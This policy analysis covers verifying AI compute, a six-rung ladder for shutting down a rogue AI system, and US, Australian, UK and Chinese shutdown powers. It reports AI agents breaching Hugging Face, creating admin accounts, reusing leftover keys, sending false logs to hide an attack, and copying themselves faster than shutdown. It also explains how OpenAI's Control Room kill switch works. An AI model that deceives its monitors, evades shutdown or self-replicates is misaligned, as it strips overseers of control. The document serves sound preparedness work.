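These methods need little new technology, so states could start using them much sooner than the technical layers. It is hard to know how well they would work, because a government could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and AI may reduce the number of people such a project needs.

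#### Looking for hidden data centres

Sensors in known data centres cannot find an unknown one. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction and checking who owns each chip and where it is. Operators would have to keep inventories of their chips, let inspectors examine them, and perhaps accept tamper-evident cameras. Fleet Intelligence already does a small part of this, but China would be very unlikely to accept an American company's software as the means of verification.

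Satellite images and inspections of suspicious buildings could help find secret data centres, but a state could hide one underground. Several smaller sites sharing one training run would be even harder to spot.

### Why the checks still need an operator

Regulators can use location checks to verify where an operator's chips are and attestation to verify which chips they are, rather than taking the operator's word, but neither method identifies the customer. An operator in Kuala Lumpur could rent all 1,000 of its B200s to a front company and pass both checks, so a regulator would still need the provider's ownership checks and billing records.

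Operators also have to maintain the equipment by installing the software, updating the firmware, and replacing broken sensors. Suppose 100 chips at a site with 10,000 stop responding. They may have failed, or someone may have smuggled them to China. An inspector could find out only by entering the building and looking for them. If the operator had no duty to keep an inventory or admit inspectors, it could report every missing chip as broken.

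Offline licensing would depend less on the operator's cooperation, because chips would stop working unless the operator obtained a new licence. But it needs chips that a skilled attacker with plenty of time cannot alter, and researchers have not yet worked out how to make them. Until they do, the regulator would have to inspect the chips for tampering.

Verification between rival states would give operators more to do. They would declare their work, host the other side's devices, store training records, and give inspectors access to chips and staff. Some would probably resist. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as states can under nuclear agreements. Each government would have to write these duties into its own law, or it could be blamed for a private company's refusal.

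Reporting duties for providers could also help inspectors decide whom to blame. If inspectors found a forbidden training run in a rented data centre, the customer might have deceived the provider, or the two might have worked together. Baker and colleagues propose that providers should have to report violations, which they should usually notice before foreign inspectors do. Failure to report would then count as evidence that the provider was involved.

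## Stopping a dangerous system: who can act at each step

If an AI system starts hacking into hospitals, someone has to stop it quickly, and only a few companies can reach the machines it runs on. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possible responses in six steps. Cutting electrical power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive.

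| Rung | Response | Who can act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
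| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | One connection is missed, or the legal powers do not fit |
| 6 | Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

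Colgan and colleagues designed the ladder for loss of control, when human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous AI system. The government can order a person who is misusing a system to stop, but after a loss of control there may be nobody able to obey such an order.

Rung 6 matters only if the earlier rungs fail. They could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because the people in charge do not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues do not treat a combined failure as mere bad luck, because a capable system could cause all of these failures at once by deceiving or threatening people.

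In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations, and runs it as an agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building that houses many companies' computers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs, so the firm notices nothing. The model's original developer cannot step in because it has no control over the agent or the hardware.

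In the example, the host, the company that leases out the capacity, has no special duties. It could do much more if it had good customer records, a contact point reachable at any hour, and a tested cut-off procedure.

### Noticing

A developer with extensive monitoring can still miss warning signs, as OpenAI did before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test. They advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal service, and it took the service offline. It resumed its cyber tests two days later.

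The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system and said the company had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

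On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring raised a new alert on 19 July, and the next day the company realised that its models had probably carried out the attack.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It believes, in hindsight, that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the people who received the June alert decided not to act, so a new rule about responding to alerts may matter more than the new monitors. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

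The host in Colgan and colleagues' example would struggle to notice the agent without outside help. It could see connections to hundreds of outside organisations, but a firm that sells cyber operations might make such connections in its normal business. A contact point would help more, because a hospital that traced the attack to the host's internet addresses could report it at once.

The host would then look up its customer and call the firm, which would check its logs and honestly reply that it had found nothing wrong. An unprepared host might accept that answer, but a better-prepared one would compare the firm's logs with its own network records, which the agent would find much harder to falsify. If the host's records showed large transfers to the hospital and the firm's logs did not, the host could no longer trust the firm's monitoring.

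### Locating the machines

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. A government's list of large training runs would not show where the system was running. Responders would usually start with an internet address used in the attack and ask the provider which account was using it.

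In the Hugging Face case, that method could have led them to the wrong people, because the agents were using accounts that belonged to two other victims. The agents had taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to launch parts of the attack. They also kept stolen credentials and attack tools in somebody else's account at a storage company that OpenAI does not name.

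OpenAI's description of the initial response does not mention a warning from Modal or the storage company. Modal confirmed that the agents had compromised the customer's application but not Modal's platform. From the outside, the activity on both customer accounts may have looked like ordinary work. Thorough identity checks would not have helped, because the account holders were real and had done nothing wrong.

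Hugging Face, the victim, and OpenAI, the developer, solved the case by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the storage account and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. An established channel between the companies' security teams might have let them compare records several days earlier.

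The firm in the example rents its machines openly, so a host with good records could find them within minutes. The host's billing records would also list any other machines the agent had ordered in the firm's name. If the firm rented through a reseller, the host would also need the reseller's records, and the reseller would need to have someone available to respond.

### Cancelling access and halting the model

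The host or the developer can cancel the credentials that a system uses to access accounts and services, but finding them all is difficult. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. The day before, agents running a different unreleased model had found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. Removing the known accounts would not have kept the agents out while that material remained.

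The host in the example can take the blunter step of disconnecting all the firm's machines from the internet, which does not require a list of credentials. The agent might still have passwords for a hundred hospitals, but it could not use them from those machines. The hospitals would still need to change the passwords in case the agent had copied them elsewhere.

A developer can act more precisely by stopping the model from producing more output. OpenAI introduced a system for this, Control Room, in November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room, which refuses all further requests from that job. If Control Room breaks down, every research job that needs a model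 is blocked.

OpenAI says that the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of Control Room receiving the instruction. The delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent approvals to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

OpenAI built Control Room after a slow response to an incident in September. An internal research model had found a way to reach an outside chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged an alert about it. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and that staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

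The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. Staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If everything worked, both steps would take about an hour in total. At Hugging Face, the agents needed just under 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator access across several clusters, so a one-hour response would have been fast enough to prevent much of the damage.

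OpenAI wants to create "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). This makes sense for research jobs, since a false alarm would only interrupt an experiment. Cloud providers should be more careful about copying the idea, because a false alarm could cut off customers such as hospitals.

Control Room also works only on machines that OpenAI runs, and programs the model has already started elsewhere may keep running after the model is stopped. Even inside one company, finding every copy takes time. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the model family behind most of the Hugging Face attack by 23 July, but found another version running on 29 July.

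### Switching off the machines

In Colgan and colleagues' example, the developer has no control over the agent and the firm does not know that anything is wrong. The host is the next company that can act. It controls the building's network connections and the power to each rack, including power from backup generators. It can turn off the machines without understanding the model or reading the customer's data.

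The host might still hesitate, because the firm is a paying customer, insists that its logs are clean, and could sue if the host cut off its service by mistake. A court order would remove much of the legal risk, but Colgan and colleagues warn that getting one takes time. The host could reduce the risk in advance with a contract that let it suspend service if specified evidence emerged, such as a confirmed attack from the customer's machines.

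Without a contact point, the hospital's warning might go unread all weekend. Without accurate records, a technician might not know which racks belonged to the firm and might have to shut down a whole room. Without a tested procedure, the technician might find that the remote switch did not work, or that the agent could access the software controlling the switch.

OpenAI's incident suggests that compromised controls are a realistic worry. On 19 July, its agents obtained hundreds of stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A host would therefore be wise to keep a way to disconnect machines by hand.

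A criminal or an AI system could also misuse the contact point by faking an emergency call to get a hospital's servers switched off. The host would need to check who was calling, for example by using known phone numbers and codes agreed in advance. It could also start by blocking the firm's outgoing connections for an hour, which would stop the attack and cause little lasting damage if the report turned out to be false.

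### Cutting the network or the power from outside

If the host refuses or cannot be reached, the government could order internet companies to disconnect the building. It would have to reach every company that connects it, because if five of six carriers complied, the agent would still be online. Colgan and colleagues consider the legal authority for such orders ill-suited to the purpose, untested, or both. An up-to-date list of connections kept by the host would make the job much easier, but a cooperative host could disconnect the machines itself.

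The last resort is to cut a data centre's power from the electricity grid. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally do this fast enough. They identify five ways a shutdown order could fail today. For example, officials may not be able to locate the AI agent, backup power may keep it running, and the order faces several legal and institutional uncertainties. The realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), that could take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere.

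Colgan and colleagues accept that the obstacles in electricity law might quickly disappear if an AI system threatened civilisation. They are more concerned about moderately dangerous systems like the one in their example, where officials would probably still feel bound by the law.

The main federal emergency power over electricity is not suited to stopping a dangerous AI system. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order companies to generate or connect electricity in an emergency, which the department's rules define as an unexpected shortage of supply. In November 2026, a federal appeals court cancelled an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open. According to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026), the court read section 202(c) as a narrow power for immediate threats to the grid's reliability. The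 ruling was not about AI, but it makes stretching section 202(c) to cover AI harder to defend.

The Energy Department has used this power on data centres, but not to stop their computers. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026) describes an 18 May order that let PJM, which operates the grid in a region that includes Virginia, direct data centres to run their backup generators as a last resort. Spotlight PA (2026) counted six such authorisations for PJM between May and July. These orders free up electricity for other users while the data centres keep running.

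#### What happens when a data centre loses the grid

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. PJM has reported three such events in Dominion Energy's service area. On 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025, data centres using about 1,500 megawatts suddenly disconnected from the grid. On 22 July 2026, a power line in northern Virginia failed, and data centres using about 3,800 megawatts switched to their own backup power.

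Equipment at these data centres detected a disturbance on the grid and automatically switched to backup power, which Power Magazine calls a clean success from inside the building. The disturbance wasn't an attempt to turn the data centres off, but the equipment would probably respond in much the same way if a utility cut the power to stop an AI system. Officials would then need someone to turn off the generators or stop fuel deliveries. An operator willing to turn off the generators could have turned off the computers instead.

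The July event also suggests that the grid could cope with losing one dangerous site. Voltage and frequency swung widely when the 3,800 megawatts of demand disappeared, but PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes. Amazon's New Carlisle site, one of the largest, can draw a little over a quarter of that. A planned disconnection would be easier to manage, because the grid operator could reduce generation at the same moment.

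Cutting grid power might still help in a few cases, for example if the operator had lost control of its systems and the site had little backup power, but it is a poor basis for an emergency plan.

### Preserving evidence

Responders also need to find out what happened, partly because the evidence may show where else the system has been. Turning off a computer erases anything held only in its working memory, which could include the agent's current instructions or the keys to its other accounts. It is usually better to disconnect the machines from the network, copy what is on them, and then turn them off. If the system might still have a way out, responders may have to turn the machines off before copying everything and lose some of the evidence.

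OpenAI did some of this well. When it took the compromised internal service offline on 5 July, it kept the stored data. After the alert on 19 July, it arranged to preserve the agents' files and remove them from the outside storage account. Credentials in those files led it to Hugging Face. It also moved the models involved to restricted storage, where investigators can still study them. Outside specialists, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked its main findings.

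In the example, the firm's own logs would be nearly worthless as evidence because the agent wrote false ones. The host's records of payments, power use and network traffic would be much more reliable. The network records might also show which organisations the agent had contacted, so responders could warn them. The host would have to save these records as soon as it received a credible report, since companies often delete detailed traffic logs after a short time.

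Delays in reporting make this harder. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In a more serious case, a victim not told for three months might leave stolen passwords in use and lose logs it would otherwise have saved. Requiring hosts to notify victims directly could shorten the delay, but only for attacks the hosts knew about.

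### Restoring service

Hugging Face closed the two routes the agents had used to run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This is the normal way to recover from a break-in, and it works when the defenders can identify everything the attacker touched.

OpenAI's first attempt at recovery in July failed. The company fixed the flaws it had found in the compromised service and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the public internet again the next day. The company's incident leaders had not yet understood how the agents were working together. OpenAI now approves each kind of work separately before restarting it, with limits on network access and additional monitoring.

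The host in the example should keep the firm's machines offline until someone independent has checked them. If it shut down more than the firm's racks, it would also want to get its other customers running again quickly, because some of them may provide essential services. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they are developing safeguards. A shutdown meant to protect one hospital could take down an AI service that another hospital depends on. The host should therefore know in advance which customers cannot safely lose service, and those customers need a way to work without it.

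### Plans and exercises

Emergency planners have begun to treat loss of control of AI as a separate subject. Colgan and colleagues take their definition of it from a 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They argue that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. A law could give an official the power to order a shutdown, but the order would achieve little if the official didn't know whom to contact.

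OpenAI's staff had alerts in June and September 2026 but did not agree on what the alerts required them to do. These cases suggest that a plan for stopping a system should specify which evidence triggers a pause, who can order it, and who takes over if that person does not answer. OpenAI is now writing such rules for itself. A host would need similar rules covering its own staff, its resellers, and the developers and government offices it might have to call.

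A shutdown exercise should test the parts of the process most likely to fail. The organisers could place a harmless program on a few rented machines, give the host only an internet address, and time how long the host takes to find the customer and disconnect the machines. They could give the customer false logs, make the usual contact unavailable, and hide a second copy of the program in another account. They should also practise restoring service, because a host that fears a long outage will hesitate to disconnect anyone.

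A tabletop discussion is cheaper than actually disconnecting test machines, but it would not reveal a broken switch or an out-of-date list of racks. Large providers already rehearse for ordinary failures, so adding this test would probably cost them little. Governments could require them to report the results, including how long each step took.

### When copies have spread

All of this assumes that responders can identify the machines the system is running on. Colgan and colleagues say a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order the shutdown.

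How fast that could happen depends partly on the size of the model. Sending the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take around 27 minutes. About 2% of the model could leave in OpenAI's 35 seconds, and five complete copies could leave in the two and a half hours that the September shutdown took. A compressed model of 35 gigabytes would take 28 seconds to send. A large copy would also need powerful machines at the other end, but a small one could run on many ordinary servers.

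No single provider can stop a system that has already been copied to many small machines. Each provider could clear only its own machines, and only if it knew what to look for. Suppose 5,000 copies are spread across 40 providers, which together delete 95% of them. If the remaining 250 copies doubled every day, there would be 5,000 again in less than five days. The providers would need to share a reliable way of recognising the system and search at about the same time. They would still miss copies on privately owned computers and at providers abroad that refused to help.

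*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options governments might try against an AI system that had spread around the world and posed an immediate, catastrophic threat: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI built to fight the system.

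## Government powers to order a shutdown

The United States has no law written to stop a dangerous AI model, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic take two models offline. On 23 July, days after the Hugging Face break-in, members of the House introduced two bills that would create an emergency power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give it to the Commerce Secretary. A Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the decision to the companies.

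| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Required finding | A listed incident has occurred | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Activities an order can stop | Running the model and giving users access | Training, release and internal use |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| First review | By Homeland Security, within five days | By Commerce, within 30 days |
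| Highest civil fine for disobeying | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |
| Prison | No | Up to 10 years for wilful violations |
| Who checks compliance | Homeland Security | Nobody in particular |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, $100 million buys about 33 million chip-hours, or 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the price halved, $100 million would buy twice as much computing, so an existing model just above the threshold could fall below it. The Secretary would have to update the definition every year, which would give officials a chance to correct this.

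A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. A developer with an extremely capable model but no customers would be exempt. OpenAI would certainly be covered because of the models it sells. The Secretary could probably also order it to stop running an unreleased model, though the drafting leaves some doubt.

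The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, would have to write rules for these companies within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The companies would need to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring finer controls, such as slowing the model, reducing its compute, disabling one ability, or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version.

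The US AI Kill Switch Act would only require CISA to consider the ability to reduce compute, although Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists it among the abilities that companies would have to maintain. An emergency order could probably still demand a cut in compute, because the bill allows any action proportionate to the incident.

#### What triggers an order

The Secretary, acting through CISA and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could issue an order after any of four kinds of incident:

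- an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it behaves in a way nobody intended and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The definition of losing control is so broad that, read literally, it could cover a customer service agent that kept giving refunds against company policy. The Secretary would then have grounds to intervene, but the order would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary probably could not shut down the whole model over the refunds.

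In another respect, the triggers are narrow, because they exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covered the whole incident. The government could reply that the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which another company's servers are not. The government's argument seems stronger, but the bill should settle the point, since its sponsors are using the Hugging Face case to promote it.

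Companies would have 15 days to report an incident to the Secretary, which is far too long for an emergency power. In a case like the Hugging Face break-in, CISA might learn of the attack only after the damage was done.

#### After the order

Under the bill, a company ordered to shut down a model would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had carried out the order. According to Anadolu Agency, Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers, but it would have to verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review. The verification requirement is the best part of the bill, because a company can honestly report that it has shut down a model while copies are still running, as OpenAI found in July.

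A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules, for example by failing to maintain a way to shut down its model, and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The smallest company covered by the bill earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so disobeying an emergency order for one day could cost it two weeks of revenue. A much larger company might find the fine bearable. The Secretary would also have to offer a hearing before imposing the fine. The Attorney General would need to ask a court for an injunction to force a company to act quickly.

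The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would remain in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill carefully sets out how to impose an order but, strangely, has no procedure for lifting one once the company has fixed the problem.

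### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is mostly about audits and safety reports, but section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders before anyone is harmed. The Secretary would first have to find that a model posed a present or impending risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

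An order could apply to any developer that had trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The bill's revenue tests apply to its auditing duties but not to emergency orders, so even a company with no revenue would be covered. The department could raise the compute threshold by regulation, but only Congress could lower it as better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute.

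Suppose Commerce issued a provisional order on 1 March requiring a developer to stop a training run. Commerce would need only a preliminary determination to do this. It would first have to give the developer a chance to respond or fix the problem, unless the danger was too close to allow this. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and Commerce would then have 30 days to decide. The order would lapse by 15 April unless Commerce had replaced it with a final order, which requires written findings and lasts up to 90 days. Commerce could renew the final order only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

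No court could hear a challenge before there was a final order, except a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A developer could therefore lose about six weeks of training to a mistaken order before any judge considered it. The hearing would offer some protection, since Commerce would have to show the developer all the information it had relied on and prove that the evidence was adequate, but the Commerce Secretary could choose the hearing officer.

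Commerce could limit an order to particular users or purposes, or allow the model to run only with specified safeguards. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, and later models trained substantially on its outputs, unless Commerce decided otherwise. A developer could therefore not avoid the order by retraining the model slightly and renaming it.

#### An exclusive power

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not avoid the bill's safeguards by using a vaguer power. However, Commerce based its June order to Anthropic on the danger of foreign military intelligence services using the models. It could claim that this was a different ground and issue the same kind of order again.

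The clause would also conflict with Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act. Other laws could authorise such restrictions only if they expressly referred to section 8, and the bill does not. If Congress passed both as written, a developer could argue that a Homeland Security order was unenforceable whenever the danger was catastrophic, which is when the order would matter most. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence to the bill that expressly refers to section 8.

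Section 8 would also seem to make some orders to companies other than the developer unenforceable, because it covers any federal action with the "purpose or effect" of stopping the developer. An example is an order from the Energy Secretary to cut off a data centre's power in order to stop a developer's model. The bill would thus block some of the later steps on Colgan and colleagues' ladder without giving Commerce a clear power to take them.

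### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy's bill would require developers that sell advanced AI models in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the government could not order them to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay.

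Leaving the shutdown switch with the company avoids most of the worries about government abuse. It would help a developer that wanted to stop its model but had never built the means to do so, but it would not stop one that noticed an alert and decided to carry on, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

### Where the bills stand in Congress

None of the three bills has become law. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a legislative tracking page, lists Lieu and Moran's bill as in committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent that bill to two committees on the day it was introduced and has taken no action since. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce all three in January unless Congress passes them unusually quickly in December.

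Lieu argued in August that Congress should pass his bill this year because AI agents were already hacking other companies. But WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) noted in mid-September that the House had a week left before it broke for the midterm elections. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators in both parties expected nothing to pass. Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

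The idea may return in another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would let the government block unsafe models, give AI companies a legal duty of care, and override state AI laws.

### Can an order reach the company hosting the model?

The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that operate a model and offer it to others, whether or not they built it. A cloud company that sold access to another developer's model through its own service could be covered if it earned $500 million from that model in a year. Homeland Security could then order it to stop serving the model. But a company that only rents out machines does not offer the model to anyone, so Homeland Security could not issue it an order.

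In Colgan and colleagues' example of an agent attacking hospitals, the mid-sized firm running the agent probably earns less than $500 million from the model, so the bill would not cover it. The bill covers the original developer, which cannot reach the machines, and gives no duties to the host that can reach them.

Homeland Security could still get evidence from the provider. The bill lets the department subpoena documents, and does not limit this power to the companies that must maintain a shutdown ability. The department could use a provider's billing records to check whether a developer had stopped using the provider's machines. The Stored Communications Act might restrict which records a subpoena could obtain, and the bill does not address that possible conflict.

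The FRONTIER Act comes closer to binding hosts. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knew about the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them in the forbidden activity. American courts use similar language to stop people from helping someone evade an injunction. If Commerce told OpenAI to stop a training run and sent Microsoft a copy of the order, Microsoft would probably risk a fine by continuing to supply the machines.

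This works only if the provider knows about the order. Commerce would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, and section 8 doesn't require it to notify the provider. A provider might therefore unknowingly keep supplying a forbidden training run for up to 45 days. Commerce could easily avoid this by also serving every order on the providers involved, but it would need to know who they were, which it could learn from a register of large customers.

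The words "in concert" also fit the case of an uncooperative developer much better than a loss of control. Suppose the developer obeys the order and shuts down its own copies of the model, but another copy keeps running in a stolen account at a second provider. That provider is not helping the developer, so an order to the developer would not clearly require the provider to turn off the machines.

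In the hospital example, Commerce might be able to issue an order to the mid-sized firm. The firm could arguably be a frontier developer itself, because the bill counts both the original training and later modifications towards the 10^26 FLOP threshold. A host that knew of the order would then have to stop supplying it. But Commerce would first have to find the host and establish that the agent threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

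Congress could cover these cases by letting officials issue temporary orders directly to compute providers. An order might identify an account, a set of machines or an internet address, and require the provider to disconnect it and preserve the records. The provider would not need to judge whether the model was dangerous. States could also require data centres to keep a tested cut-off procedure, because the FRONTIER Act's limits on state law protect AI developers, not the companies that rent machines to them.

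### Countries that can give orders to data centres

#### Australia

Australia already has a power of this kind under its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which covers companies that store or process data, as well as hospitals, energy companies and organisations in other sectors. Parliament added emergency powers for serious cyberattacks in 2021 and extended some of them to other serious incidents in 2024. The Act's coverage does not depend on who developed an AI model or how much compute went into it.

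Australia's home affairs minister can authorise action if an incident is affecting a critical asset and threatens serious harm to the country's stability, defence or security. The minister must also conclude that no other regulatory system offers a practical and effective response.

Officials can first demand information. If the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident, they can direct it to take a specific action, such as disconnecting a server. As a last resort in a cyber incident, if the prime minister and defence minister agree, they can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, to intervene. Its staff can then alter or disconnect the computers directly. Neither US House bill would allow that.

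An authorisation lasts up to 20 days. Disobeying a direction is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A company that obeys in good faith is protected from claims for damages, so a host could disconnect a customer without working out whether the customer would sue.

If an AI agent on a host's machines were attacking Australian hospitals, the law would cover the situation fairly well, because the hospitals are critical assets and the host belongs to a regulated sector. It would not cover a large training run that had not yet harmed anything, unless the minister thought a serious incident was imminent. There seems to be no public record of a minister using the strongest powers on a data centre, so it is unclear how quickly the process would work. The process would not have helped with the Medicare breach, because the government heard about the breach too late.

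#### The United Kingdom

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, treats data centres as essential services. As introduced, it covers sites with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company uses the site only for itself. It would therefore apply to large data centres that developers such as Google run for their own use, as well as to those that rent out computing.

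A minister could direct a regulated company to take action, or stop doing something, if a threat to its network or computer systems created a risk to national security. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate. The maximum fine for disobeying would be £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For a large cloud company, this could be much more than the total from $20 million a day, at least for the first few weeks.

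The power addresses the security of computer systems, not the danger of a model. It would easily cover an agent that had taken over a data centre's own software. It might not cover an agent that attacked other people from machines a customer was lawfully renting, because the data centre's systems would be working normally. The minister would probably have to argue that the attack threatened the victims' systems, and it is unclear whether that would be enough. The power is also too new to have a record of use.

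#### China

Chinese emergency law covers four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. Officials began extending this framework to AI in 2025. It gives them a general plan for handling incidents, but much of the detail for the first two phases is still missing. The American bills mostly cover response, and include some preparation by developers but little about recovery.

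Under China's Cybersecurity Law, officials can require network operators to take technical measures to remove the danger during a cyber incident. The law's definition of network operators includes network owners, network managers and companies that provide services over networks, so officials can give these orders to the developer, the cloud provider or both. With the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet, authorities can also restrict communications across a whole region.

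China has shown that it can disconnect a region. After riots in Xinjiang in 2009, years before the present law, the authorities cut off most of the region's internet access for about ten months. The shutdown was a response to political unrest, not to a computer system, and it shows why people worry about giving governments such powers. Chinese law places fewer independent checks on these powers than American or Australian law does.

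### Objections to a shutdown power

#### A government could abuse it

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it disliked or to favour a competitor. The June order to Anthropic makes this worry hard to dismiss, since it came during a wider conflict between the company and the administration, and officials never published their technical evidence. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an order could last indefinitely, and a hostile Secretary would not need much evidence to issue one, because models often do things that nobody intended.

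Supporters of a new law can reply that the government has already claimed a shutdown power without one, so the law should be compared with more orders like the one in June, not with a world where officials cannot intervene. The FRONTIER Act would require written findings, set deadlines, and eventually let a court review the order. These safeguards improve on the June letter, which took effect immediately and had no end date. They would be stronger if a judge could hear an urgent challenge to a provisional order.

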